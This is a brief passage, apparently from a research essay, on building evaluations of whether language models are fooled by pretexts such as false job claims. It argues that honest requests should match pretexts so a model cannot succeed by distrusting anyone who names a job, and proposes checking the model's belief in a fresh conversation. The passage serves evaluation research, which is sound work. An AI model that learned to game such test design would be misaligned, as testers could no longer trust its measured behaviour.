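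The honest requests would have to closely resemble the pretexts, just as an actor's recommendation has to be paired with a cardiologist's. If every pretext mentions a job title and no honest request does, a model can do well by distrusting anyone who mentions a job. It would then wrongly distrust real nurses and locksmiths.

Researchers could measure the model's belief as well as its behaviour by asking it in a fresh conversation whether the story is true, much as Huang and colleagues asked their question again on its own. They could then compare the answer with what the model did when someone made the request.
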